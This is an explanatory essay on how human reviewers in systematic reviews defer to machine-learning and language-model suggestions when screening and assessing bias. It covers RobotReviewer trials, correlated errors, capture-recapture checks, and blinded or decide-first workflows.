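RobotReviewer is a machine-learning system that assesses the risk of bias in randomised trials. It rates the risk as "low" or "high/unclear" on several questions, such as whether the researchers properly concealed which treatment the next participant would receive, and highlights text in the paper to support each suggested rating. It predates the use of large language models in reviews, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate current systems are. The trials of RobotReviewer are still useful because they recorded how people edited its suggestions.

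Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, recruited 41 volunteers, most of whom had completed several systematic reviews. Each assessed four trial reports on four questions. For two randomly chosen reports, RobotReviewer had already filled in the judgements and highlighted the text, and the volunteers could change anything before approving it. For the other two, they started with an unmarked paper. They took an average of 755 seconds with suggestions and 824 without. After adjusting for differences between people, Soboczenski and colleagues estimated that the suggestions made the work 25% faster.

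The volunteers accepted 301 of the 328 suggested judgements. They left the highlighted text unchanged in 202 cases, edited part of it in 113 and replaced it entirely in 13. *Using RobotReviewer to assist humans in conducting risk of bias assessments*, a conference abstract about the same trial, concluded that people had engaged meaningfully with the suggestions rather than accepting them automatically.

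The edits support that conclusion. The volunteers changed the highlights in 126 of 328 cases, which somebody approving everything would not have done, and adjusting highlights means reading at least some of the paper. One participant worried that highlights might distract reviewers from examining the rest of it. But the volunteers changed only 27 judgements, about 8%, and the judgement is what a review usually uses in its analysis. They may have thought carefully and agreed with RobotReviewer, or accepted its judgements and tidied up the supporting quotations.

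We don't know how often people disagreed with RobotReviewer when they could not see its suggestions. If that was also 8% of the time, d was zero. If it was 16%, d was about 50%, and if it was 24%, d was about 67%. Soboczenski and colleagues write that they could not calculate changes for the manual assessments, because those volunteers had no suggestions to change. But they could have compared the manual judgements with the suggestions RobotReviewer would have made for the same papers. The volunteers received their papers at random, so this would have given a fair estimate of how often people disagree with suggestions they haven't seen.

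The same problem affects the recall of 0.90 and precision of 0.87 for the highlighted text. Recall is the share of text in the volunteer's final version that RobotReviewer had suggested, and precision is the share of RobotReviewer's suggested text that the volunteer kept. Soboczenski and colleagues compared the suggestions with the volunteers' edited versions of them, so the less a volunteer edited, the better RobotReviewer appeared.

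Suppose a paper contains four sentences relevant to whether the trial was properly blinded, and RobotReviewer highlights two of them. If a volunteer approves these and adds no others, the final version contains the same two sentences. Measured against that version, RobotReviewer's recall is 100%, although it found only half of the relevant text. If it had highlighted two irrelevant sentences and the volunteer had approved those, its recall and precision would both have been 100%.

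The 202 cases that nobody edited account for much of the average, because unchanged suggestions automatically score 1.00. For the other 126, the reported averages imply a recall of about 0.74 and a precision of about 0.66. These figures are also imperfect measures of quality, because a person who edits one bad sentence may still overlook another. It would be fairer to compare the suggestions with the text that other people highlighted in the unmarked papers, although two careful reviewers can choose different sentences to support the same judgement.

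Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, tested RobotReviewer in two live reviews at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. They had hoped to compare it with fully manual assessment, but neither project leader wanted a manual group, so they compared two ways of using the software and instructed reviewers to read its assessments. Six reviewers took part, and the reviews included 26 trials. The data included two people's separate assessments for 14 trials and only one person's for the other 12.

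The reviewers agreed with RobotReviewer on 133 of 160 answers, or 83%. The final answers they later agreed on together matched the individual reviewer's answers in 130 of 160 cases, or 81%. Jardim and colleagues concluded that RobotReviewer was as accurate as any one reviewer. This conclusion depends on the final answers being correct, but the reviewers had read RobotReviewer's assessments before settling on them. A wrong suggestion that persuaded both reviewers would therefore be counted as correct.

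The corrections suggest that the reviewers were paying attention. Of the 27 answers they changed, 13 concerned whether the people measuring the trial's outcomes knew which treatment each participant had received. This was one of four questions, so an even spread would have put about seven corrections there. When the reviewers corrected each other, only five of 32 changes concerned this question, according to the paper's breakdown. The reviewers seem to have recognised a particular weakness in the software and largely agreed about the right answers. The corrections show that they caught some of the software's errors, but we can't tell from them how many errors they missed.

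The reviewers were also sceptical of automation. Even after seeing results showing RobotReviewer performing on a par with humans, they did not want to change their usual procedures, and they thought discussion between people was better. Less experienced reviewers were generally more positive about the tool than experienced ones, but both groups changed its answers about equally often, with a median of one correction per trial. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to assume that reviewers who say they are sceptical override more of the model's answers.

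Newer models have prompted similar proposals for combining humans and AI. HIFA's *Peer reviewers using AI to conduct instant 'peer review'* (2026), a post on a health-information forum, quotes the conclusion of a study by Lettner and colleagues that compared AI with humans on risk of bias. They found AI reliable for objective parts of the assessment but limited where judgements depended on interpretation or context, and suggested that experts should evaluate its initial assessments. People would then be correcting the model mainly on the hardest questions, and dependent checkers in the Swedish census were less effective on the harder item.

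Reviews now also use general-purpose models to propose screening decisions. In *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*, Claude classified 687 records and gave a one-line reason for each decision. The reviewers examined in full the 24 records it proposed to keep and re-screened a random sample of 66 of the 663 it proposed to exclude. They agreed with all 66 exclusions.

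The result is reassuring, but a sample this small could miss a serious problem. If 28 of the 663 proposed exclusions had been wrong, there would still have been about a 5% chance that the sample contained none of them. Claude proposed to keep fewer than 28 records in total. The calculation also assumes that the re-screeners would have recognised a wrong exclusion, but anyone who knew where the sample came from also knew that Claude had proposed excluding every record in it.

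### When people check each other's data

Reviewers who extract data without AI must choose between dependent and independent verification, as the census offices did. A second person can either check the first person's entries against the paper or extract the data separately.

A second person is worth having. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the protocol for a randomised trial of the software, cites a study in which about 30% of items extracted by one person differed from the correct answer. The study counted any small discrepancy as an error, and experience made no difference to the error rate. In the protocol's pilot data, however, less experienced people made more errors. Numerical results caused the most trouble. People either copied them incorrectly or overlooked information that was in the paper.

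A checker can catch a miscopied number by looking at the page it came from. An omission is harder to catch because there is no entry to compare with the paper, so the checker has to search for something that may not exist. The field staff who checked lists for missing homes had the same difficulty. Similarly, a reviewer may correct every number a model extracts and still miss an outcome it left out.

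In Harris and French's comparison, experts found about a sixth fewer errors when they could see the first answer. This is only a rough guide, because medical coding differs from extracting trial results. But it compares two ways of using skilled people on the same material, which is more informative than comparing a checked extraction with one person's work, because almost any second look would improve on 30% errors, even one by a checker who often defers.

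### Short experiments and long reviews

The volunteers in the 2019 RobotReviewer trial saw suggestions for two papers, and the clinicians who used LEADS saw its scores for 150 studies each. A reviewer in a large project may see a model's recommendations for thousands of studies, and their trust in the model can change along the way. A reviewer who checks every recommendation in the first hour may stop checking once the model has been right 200 times, or may learn which kinds of study it tends to get wrong.

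In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) examined 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes like these. They propose separating four effects. The *immediate effect* is the difference assistance makes when someone first receives it. The *habituation effect* is the further difference made by having had it all along. These two add up to the *global effect*, which compares constant assistance with none. The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost assistance with people who never had it.

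Suppose reviewers who have never used a model have a sensitivity of 90%. Their sensitivity rises to 93% when they first see its recommendations, but falls to 86% after 2,000 records with the model, and to 84% if the team then removes the recommendations. In this invented example, the immediate effect is +3 points, the habituation effect is −7 and the global effect is −4. The skilling effect is −6, because the reviewers have become worse at screening on their own. A half-hour trial would probably detect only the three-point gain, and its results would support using the tool.

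Another problem arises when the same person gets help on some cases and not others, as in the LEADS and 2019 RobotReviewer studies, because the assisted cases may change how that person works on later unassisted ones. If using a model has made people careless, they will do worse without it too, and the comparison will understate the harm. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased estimates of the global effect when people grow more reliant on the algorithm, tire of its alerts, or gradually learn when to trust it.

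They recommend giving some people assistance throughout and others none, while the rest gain or lose it at different times. The algorithm runs for everyone, and the researchers record its recommendation even when they hide it. In screening, this design would show how often reviewers disagreed with the model on their first day, after a month of seeing its answers, and after the team hid those answers again.

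## What a review loses when human and model are not independent

Suppose a model serves as the second reviewer, and a record goes forward to full-text reading if either the human or the model includes it. Pairs of humans often screen this way, as they did in the reviews analysed in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*. Under this rule, the team loses a relevant study only when both reviewers exclude it. If the human defers to the model, the harm therefore depends on how many of the model's wrong exclusions the human would otherwise have caught.

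### The share of relevant studies that both miss

Let h be the share of relevant studies that the human would miss working alone, and a the share that the model misses. If the human cannot see the model's answer and the two make their mistakes independently, then:

- Share lost with blinding = h × a

Now let the human see the model's exclusions. The model still misses a share a of the relevant studies. The human would have missed a share h of those anyway. The human would have kept the rest, 1 − h, but now gives up a share d of them, where d is the deference rate. So:

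- Share lost with visible exclusions = a × [h + (1 − h)d]

Suppose there are 100 relevant studies, and the human misses 13% of them (h) and the model 10% (a). The model wrongly excludes ten. A blinded human catches 8.7 of those on average, so the team loses 1.3. If the human sees the model's answers and drops 30% of those corrections in deference to it (d), the team loses another 2.6, for a total of 3.9. With full deference it loses all ten, as it would if the model worked alone. The 30% is illustrative. To measure its own d, a team would have to hide the model's answers on some records.

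Deference increases the loss by a larger factor when the reviewer is more careful. If the reviewer would miss only 5% working alone, the same 30% deference raises the loss from 0.5 studies to about 3.4, nearly seven times as many. For the reviewer who misses 13%, the loss triples.

Deferring to the model's inclusions raises the human's sensitivity but not that of the whole process. Of the 90 relevant studies that the model keeps, the human alone would miss 11.7. If seeing "include" changes the human's mind in 30% of those cases, the human keeps 3.5 more relevant studies. This outweighs the 2.6 lost by deferring to the model's exclusions, so the human's sensitivity rises from 87% to 87.9%. The 3.5 would have gone forward anyway because the model included them, but both the human and the model now exclude the 2.6. The sensitivity of the whole process therefore falls from 98.7% to 96.1%. An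 experiment that compared only individual reviewers with and without the model would still record an improvement.

A team with one reviewer, whose decision is final, would get that improvement, losing 12.1 studies with the model's advice instead of 13 without it. The advice becomes a problem when a team counts the advised reviewer and the model as two separate assessors.

### Realistic miss rates

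The 13% comes from a randomised trial, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited 280 people through Cochrane's crowdsourcing platform and randomly assigned them to screen abstracts on either a drug or a public health topic. They then compared the participants' 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts with two published reviews. Single screeners had a sensitivity of 86.6% (95% confidence interval 80.6% to 91.2%), and pairs had a sensitivity of 97.5%.

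Single screeners missed 16% of relevant studies on the public health topic and 9% on the drug topic, according to a conference abstract on the same trial, *The accuracy of single- versus dual-reviewer abstract screening* (Gartlehner and Affengruber, 2020). Experience with reviews made no statistically significant difference. Other evidence suggests that practised screeners often miss fewer than 13% of relevant studies. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* collected 23 single screenings, excluding evaluations of students and people without screening experience. The median miss rate was 5%, with a range of 0 to 58%, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022).

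The model's miss rate varies even more. The 10% in the example is about what the better models achieved in some of the medical reviews described earlier, but software engineering looks much worse. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) reports that eight models from this year missed 59% of the relevant papers on average in a sample of records from 24 reviews. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 62% and GPT-5.5 59%. Newer models have since replaced both, and some of the eligibility criteria concerned details that an abstract rarely gives, such as publication venue. Still, if the model's miss rate, a, is 59% and the other figures are unchanged, the team would lose about 8 of 100 relevant studies with blinding, 23 with a deference rate of 30%, and 59 with full deference.

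Blinding cannot make a poor model useful. In *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI* (Gartlehner, Wagner and colleagues, 2019), five professional teams screened the same abstracts. Each team trained an older machine-learning tool on 300 records, then used it in place of one of the two screeners. The remaining screener did not see its predictions. Across the five teams there were 144 chances to catch a relevant study. The humans alone missed 32, the tool alone missed 124, and the two together missed 31.

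If errors had been independent and either vote had been enough to keep a study, the teams should have missed about 27 studies. Instead, a second human settled every conflict, so some of the gap may be studies that the tool kept and the adjudicator excluded. A team that blinds its reviewer can still lose the benefit at adjudication.

### Checks that look better as the losses grow

A team cannot count the relevant studies it has missed, so it relies on indirect checks. One comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a researcher catches some, marks them, puts them back and fishes again. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch probably took about a tenth of the fish. For a review, the *capture-recapture* estimate of all the relevant studies is:

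- N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 is the number of relevant studies the first assessor found, n2 the number the second found, and m the number both found. *Use of the capture-recapture technique* applied the idea to literature searching, comparing a database search of one diabetes journal with an independent hand search. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* applied it to a surgical review that had found 40 articles, and estimated that the review had missed three more, with a confidence interval from zero to six.

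In the running example, the method works with blinding and independent errors. The human finds 87 studies, the model finds 90, and both find 78.3, so N is 100. Together they have found 98.7 studies, and the team correctly concludes that about 1.3 are missing.

If the human defers to the model 30% of the time in both directions, the human's total is 87.9, the model's is still 90, and the overlap rises to 81.8. N falls to 96.7. The team has found 96.1 studies, so it concludes that it has missed 0.6, but it has actually missed 3.9.

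The error arises because the formula uses the human's success rate on studies the model found to estimate the human's success rate on studies the model missed. A human who defers to the model keeps 91% of the first group, partly by copying, but only 61% of the second. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* states the general rule that positive dependence between two sources makes the estimate too low and negative dependence makes it too high. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture* gives an example of negative dependence. Two sources that overlapped less than expected gave an estimate of 958 breast cancer cases, which fell to 803 when the researchers pooled the two and compared them with a third source. They could not have tested for the dependence without the third source, so a review team with only a human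 and a model cannot test for it either.

Two other common checks go wrong in the same direction:

| Per 100 relevant studies | Blinded | 30% deference | Full deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies lost | 1.3 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Losses estimated by capture-recapture | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Human and model agree | 79.6% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Model's sensitivity, judged against the human's decisions | 90% | 93.1% | 100% |

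Reviewers who defer to the model give up their disagreements with it, so agreement rises. A team that saw its agreement improve after making the model's recommendations visible might credit clearer criteria or better training.

High agreement is weak evidence even when nobody defers, because most records are irrelevant and easy to reject. In the DistillerAI study, agreement between the blinded human and the tool was 0.85, where 1 is perfect, even though the tool found only 14% of the relevant studies. Overall accuracy has the same weakness. In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) point to a model that scored 96% accuracy on one review while finding none of its 172 relevant papers. They recommend prioritizing "lost evidence", the share of relevant papers that the model excludes.

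Some teams nonetheless use agreement to decide when a model is ready. Christen, Shehada and colleagues (2026), in *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response*, plan to refine their model's instructions on batches of 300 abstracts until it matches human decisions at least 98% of the time. Two people will judge those abstracts independently, which guards against deference to the model. But if only six abstracts in a batch were relevant, a model that excluded all 300 would still reach 98% agreement.

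The last row of the table concerns validation, where a team uses human decisions as the answer key for the model. If the human worked blind, the key's errors don't favour the model. In the example, the model keeps 90% of the studies that the human keeps, which is its true sensitivity. If the human saw the model's answers, the key repeats some of the model's wrong exclusions, so the team doesn't count them as misses. The measured miss rate drops from 10% to 6.9%, although the model has not changed. RobotReviewer's recall of 0.90 had the same flaw.

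The problem remains when another model's answers replace the human answer key. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used some models' answers to grade others on multiple-choice questions. The grading models overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake.

### When the same abstract misleads both

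The formula h × a holds only if a study the model misses is no harder for the human than any other. That is doubtful, because a tired reviewer could exclude the tai chi abstract, with its "adults attending community clinics", for the same reason as the model, without seeing the model's answer. Blinding stops one assessor from influencing the other, but the same abstract can still mislead both.

Suppose 80 of the 100 relevant studies have clear abstracts and 20 have vague ones. In this invented example, the human misses 5% of the clear ones and 45% of the vague ones, while the model misses 2.5% and 40%. Overall, the human still misses 13 studies and the model 10, and their errors are independent within each group.

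| | 80 clear abstracts | 20 vague abstracts | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone misses | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Model misses | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Both miss, human blinded | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Both miss, 30% deference | 0.7 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

The blinded team now loses 3.7 studies instead of 1.3, almost as many as the team in the first example lost through deference. Capture-recapture would again underestimate the loss, putting it at 0.7 studies.

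The benefit of blinding also shrinks. If J is the share of relevant studies that both the human and the model miss when the human is blinded, then a review with visible exclusions loses J + d(a − J), and blinding saves d(a − J). It saved 2.6 studies in the first example and saves 1.9 here. If the human would have missed every study that the model misses, J equals a and blinding saves nothing. But if reviewers defer most on vague abstracts, the saving would be larger than a single average d suggests.

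How much human errors overlap is uncertain. In the randomised trial of single screeners, pairs missed 2.5% of relevant studies, compared with the 1.8% expected if their errors were independent. The difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for pairs runs from 1.2% to 4.9%. The evidence from irrelevant records is firmer. A single screener let through about 21% of them, so if one vote was enough to include a record, pairs making independent errors should have let through 37%. The actual pairs let through 31%, which suggests that both screeners were often misled by the same abstracts.

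Affengruber and colleagues' review includes a more dramatic case. Two people screened each record for an orthopaedic scoping review and still wrongly excluded 11 of the 134 eligible publications, because the titles and abstracts were uninformative. If their errors had been independent, each screener would have had to miss about 29% of the eligible publications to produce that result. This is a single case, and Affengruber and colleagues rated the account as having a high risk of bias. The team recovered all 11 by checking the reference lists of the included studies, a method that does not depend on how well an abstract is written.

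People and models do not always have trouble with the same abstracts, though. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model decisions on more than 1,000 papers from six software engineering reviews. In 49 cases, a model excluded a paper that the humans kept. The researchers traced 10 of these to abstracts that left out important information and 12 to key terms that the model read too narrowly. In one case, a paper on estimating software effort never mentioned expert judgement, the subject of the review, but the humans kept it to avoid losing a potentially relevant study.

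Blinding protects these decisions. However, Mäntylä and colleagues examined only disagreements, so their comparison left out papers that both humans and models wrongly excluded. It therefore cannot show how large J is.

### Why two models agreeing is weaker evidence than it looks

A review team could use a second model, which can assess abstracts without seeing the first one's answers. Eicher and da Silva (2026), in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, screened abstracts this way, with models from DeepSeek and Mistral, and sent disagreements to a person. They caution that agreement between the models shows consistency but does not establish accuracy. Two models may make the same mistakes because they read the same abstract and can share training data and ways of interpreting text.

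Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect of such sharing. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer for each of 1,000 items. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent errors would have made it right 99.99% of the time.

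Kohli then converted the correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

- Effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which runs from zero for unrelated errors to one for identical ones. Nine models with a φ of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent votes, and two models with the same correlation are worth 1.4. Kohli found that item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved.

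Newer models may not be more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. That figure doesn't transfer directly to screening, where the only possible error on a relevant study is to exclude it. For screening, it matters whether two models miss the same studies, which is closer to what Kohli measured.

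Overall agreement cannot answer that question. Huotala and colleagues compared nine models on all 34,528 records in their dataset and found an average agreement of 0.86 on a scale adjusted for chance, although the models missed about half of the relevant papers. Because only 12% of the records were relevant, two models that each missed half of those independently would disagree on only about 6% of all records as a result. The variation in performance between reviews is more informative, and it was larger than the variation between models. Averaged over the models, the share of relevant papers missed ranged from 18% in one review to 85% in another, so if one model does badly on a review, a replacement probably will too.

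Correlated errors matter most for records that no person will read. Christen and colleagues plan to run two models in parallel. According to the summary of their protocol, people will verify all decisions, but in the procedure itself they see only the records that at least one model includes or marks as uncertain. If each model independently missed 10% of the relevant studies, both would miss 1 in 100. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, both would miss 4.5 in 100.

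A blinded human could be a better partner for the first model than the second model is, even with a higher miss rate. In the invented examples above, a team whose human misses 13% loses 1.3 studies if errors are independent and 3.7 if vague abstracts mislead both the human and the model. Kohli's correlation comes from a different task and older models, so the comparison is only suggestive. A team choosing a second assessor should still consider which of the first assessor's mistakes the candidate would catch, as well as the candidate's error rate.

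## Blinded workflows and what can leak through them

A team can keep the model's answer away from the human in several ways. The human and the model can screen in parallel, the software can reveal the model's answer after each human decision, the model can check the human's exclusions at the end, or the software can hide the answer on a random subset of records. These workflows differ in how many decisions the human makes without the model's answer, how much effort they take, and how the team handles disagreements.

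### Screening in parallel

The reviewer sees the tai chi record's title and abstract, along with the eligibility criteria. The model receives the same text and criteria, but its decision goes into a file that the reviewer cannot open. The team locks both sets of decisions before merging them. If the human and the model disagree, the team either sends the record to full-text review automatically or asks an adjudicator to decide.

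Laskowski, Hambruch and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing gender disparities in the efficacy of psychological interventions for behavioral addictions*, plan a version of this with two humans. A language model will act as a "non-authoritative" extra reviewer of titles and abstracts, and a single "include" or "unsure" from any of the three will send a record to full-text review. The model must first exclude at least 95% of the irrelevant records in a set that humans have already screened. Laskowski and colleagues state no minimum sensitivity, which is reasonable when the model cannot remove a record that a human wants to keep.

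That reasoning holds only if the humans cannot see the model's decisions. With the miss rates used earlier (13% for each human and 10% for the model) and independent errors, two humans alone would miss 1.7 of every 100 relevant studies, and adding a model whose decisions they could not see would reduce that to 0.2. If both humans could see the model's exclusions and deferred to them 30% of the time, the team would miss 1.5, which is almost no improvement over two humans alone.

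Laskowski and colleagues will log prompts, decisions and reasons from the model with timestamps, but they do not say whether the humans can see the model's output before deciding. The humans will work in Covidence and the model will run in R, a separate programming environment, which makes accidental disclosure less likely.

Brennan, O'Dowd and colleagues (2026), in *High ambient temperatures and hypertensive disorders of pregnancy*, also plan to run a model alongside two humans. The model's results will not determine which studies enter the review, but people will recheck any study that only the model finds. The team will use the humans' decisions to measure the model's sensitivity and specificity.

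Brennan and colleagues state that the two humans will be blinded to each other, but do not say whether they will be blinded to the model. If they can see the model's output, its measured sensitivity may be inflated in the same way as RobotReviewer's recall. The protocol does not name the two screeners, and one of its authors is developing the screening system. If that author is a screener, they might know what the system tends to exclude even without seeing its decisions.

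### Committing before the reveal

In a commit-first workflow, the reviewer decides with the same information as in parallel screening, but the software shows the model's answer as soon as it has saved the reviewer's decision. The reviewer moves on if the two agree, and otherwise can reconsider while the abstract is still fresh in their mind. The software should store the original decision and any later change separately, because only the original is independent of the model.

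If the software reveals the model's answers frequently, the reviewer also learns what the model tends to do. After seeing several hundred answers, a reviewer might notice that the model excludes abstracts that describe their populations vaguely, and start excluding them too. The reviewer's later first decisions would then depend partly on the model, even though the software hid its answer each time. The team can reduce this risk by revealing answers only after each batch of, say, 500 records, but the reviewer then has to reread the disputed abstracts.

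### Checking the human's exclusions

*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) contrasts "human in the loop" screening, where a person reviews the model's work, with "AI in the loop" screening, where people screen first and the model acts as a second screener. One version of "AI in the loop" screening saves work by using the model only to check exclusions. A person screens every record and locks the decisions before the model screens the excluded records. A person then looks again at any that the model would have kept. This way, the model can help the team recover the tai chi trial if it was excluded, but cannot cause the team to lose it.

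Models may rescue few papers that humans wrongly excluded. In the six sets of software engineering papers that Mäntylä and colleagues examined, models kept 59 papers that humans had excluded. The researchers attributed only one of these disagreements to human error. It occurred in a set of 162 papers that one person had screened. Four of the six sets had already been through at least two human screeners, so they probably contained fewer mistakes. In the 162-paper set, the person who checked the disagreements had also made the original decisions and may have been inclined to defend them.

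### Blinding a random subset

A team that wants the speed of visible recommendations can hide them on, say, 200 of 2,000 records. The reviewer decides those 200 unaided, and the software locks each decision before revealing the model's answer. The team can then estimate the deference rate by comparing how often the reviewer disagrees with hidden and visible answers. The software should choose the records at random and scatter them through the queue, because a reviewer's first 200 decisions may differ from later ones.

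The other 1,800 records have no protection, so the subset is mainly useful for measurement, and even there it has weaknesses. Reviewers can tell which records are in the subset because the recommendation is missing, and they may read those more carefully. The sample may also be too small. If an unaided reviewer would keep 4% of all records against the model's advice, a subset of 200 would contain only about eight such cases.

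*LLM-Assisted Scoping Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Public Health* (Borges, Machado and colleagues, 2026) used several safeguards, including having human reviewers assess "a subset of titles" without seeing the model's output. GPT-4o-mini classified 1,120 records, often from the title alone, and marked 349 as relevant. Two authors reviewed those 349 and discussed each one until they agreed. Reviewers also examined the records the model had not selected and found no further eligible studies.

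Borges and colleagues do not report the subset's size, how they chose it, or how often the blinded reviewers agreed with the model. They also write more broadly in their methods that reviewers validated records without access to the model's decisions. But anyone reviewing the 349 records marked as relevant already knew the model's decision on each one.

The human review ended with 349 included studies, the same number that the model had selected, so people seem to have overturned none of its 1,120 decisions, apart from removing duplicates. The criterion was broad, so the model may have made very few mistakes, but the result would be the same if reviewers had deferred to it. The blinded subset could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report its results.

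### What each design costs in human hours

To compare the time needed to screen 2,000 records, we assume that a reviewer screens 100 an hour unaided and 200 an hour when the model's answer is visible. The unaided rate is somewhat slower than that of the neurology trainees who worked without summaries. We also assume that an unaided reviewer disagrees with the model on 200 records, keeping 80 that it excludes and excluding 120 that it keeps, and that someone spends 90 seconds on each disagreement and settles it correctly. The miss rates and the deference rate are the same as above, and errors are again independent.

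| Workflow | Hours screening | Hours on disagreements | Total hours | Lost per 100 relevant studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans, no model | 40 | 5 | 45 | 1.7 |
| One human and a model in parallel | 20 | 5 | 25 | 1.3 |
| Commit-first, original decisions kept | 20 | 5 | 25 | 1.3 |
| Model checks the human's exclusions | 20 | 3 | 23 | 1.3 |
| Random 10% blinded, the rest visible | 11 | 3.7 | 14.7 | 3.6 |
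| Model's answer always visible | 10 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 3.9 |

With these figures, parallel screening takes 11.5 hours longer than showing the model's answers and keeps 2.6 more of every 100 relevant studies, or about one study if the search found 40 relevant ones. Whether one study is worth 11.5 hours depends on the review, but parallel screening still takes 20 hours less than using two humans. Part of the apparent time saving from showing the answers comes from reviewers deferring to the model, because a reviewer who gives up 60 disagreements saves the team 90 minutes of discussion.

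A team could avoid those discussions by sending every disputed record to full-text review. In the parallel workflow, that would save five hours. But if discussion would have ruled out 100 of the 200 disputed records, the team would have to read 100 more papers, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each.

### Whether deciding first protects people

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test of *cognitive forcing functions*, designs that interrupt automatic agreement with an AI. They analysed data from 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing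 the suggestion.

On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, they chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. People without AI chose the right one 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all questions, people did about equally well with forcing designs (57%) and immediate suggestions (56%), and better than without AI (42%).

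The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a pause. Participants tended to prefer the designs that protected them least, which could be a problem for a review team whose members can turn the protection off.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the effect of the order of judgement and advice more directly by randomly assigning 240 trainee teachers in China to decide before seeing an AI's recommendation, see the recommendation first, or work without AI. The trainees read descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a deliberate but plausible error.

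| Final answers, among the participants analysed | Decided first | Saw AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the AI's wrong plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Deciding first improved final accuracy a lot when the AI's advice was wrong and lowered it by only one point when the advice was right. Taken at face value, these results mean that deciding first improves accuracy overall if the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. This threshold is very uncertain because it depends on the one-point difference, and the data are also compatible with a much larger loss or a small gain when the advice is right.

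Experiments on legal decisions gave similar results. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people's verdicts fitted the testimony better when they decided before seeing a wrong AI assessment. In the smaller of two experiments, people who saw a correct assessment first were more accurate than those who decided first, but there was no significant difference in the larger one. *Thinking Twice* (2026) found that people solved brain teasers better if they made an unaided attempt before getting AI help. The AI's answers were always helpful, so the benefit cannot have come from catching its mistakes.

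Deciding first does not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients might become violent. They failed most clearly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. None of these experiments involved screening abstracts, where a reviewer may make thousands of short decisions and mistakes are rarely noticed.

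### When people anchor on their own answer

Reviewers who decide before seeing the model's recommendation may anchor on their own decision instead. A reviewer who has just excluded the tai chi trial may look for reasons to defend that decision when the model recommends including it. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants record an independent estimate before seeing an AI's analysis, but warn that a mistaken first estimate can become an anchor. They have not yet tested their proposal on accountants.

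*Who Goes First?* (2022) provides the clearest evidence for this objection. In its experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its results from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first. On findings where radiologists usually agree, deciding first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right.

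After seeing the AI's results, the eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. At least 65 of the 70 changes were towards the AI's answer. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists overall, so they probably rejected many correct answers. The experiment found no clear difference in the time taken, but individual speeds varied so much that it could easily have missed one.

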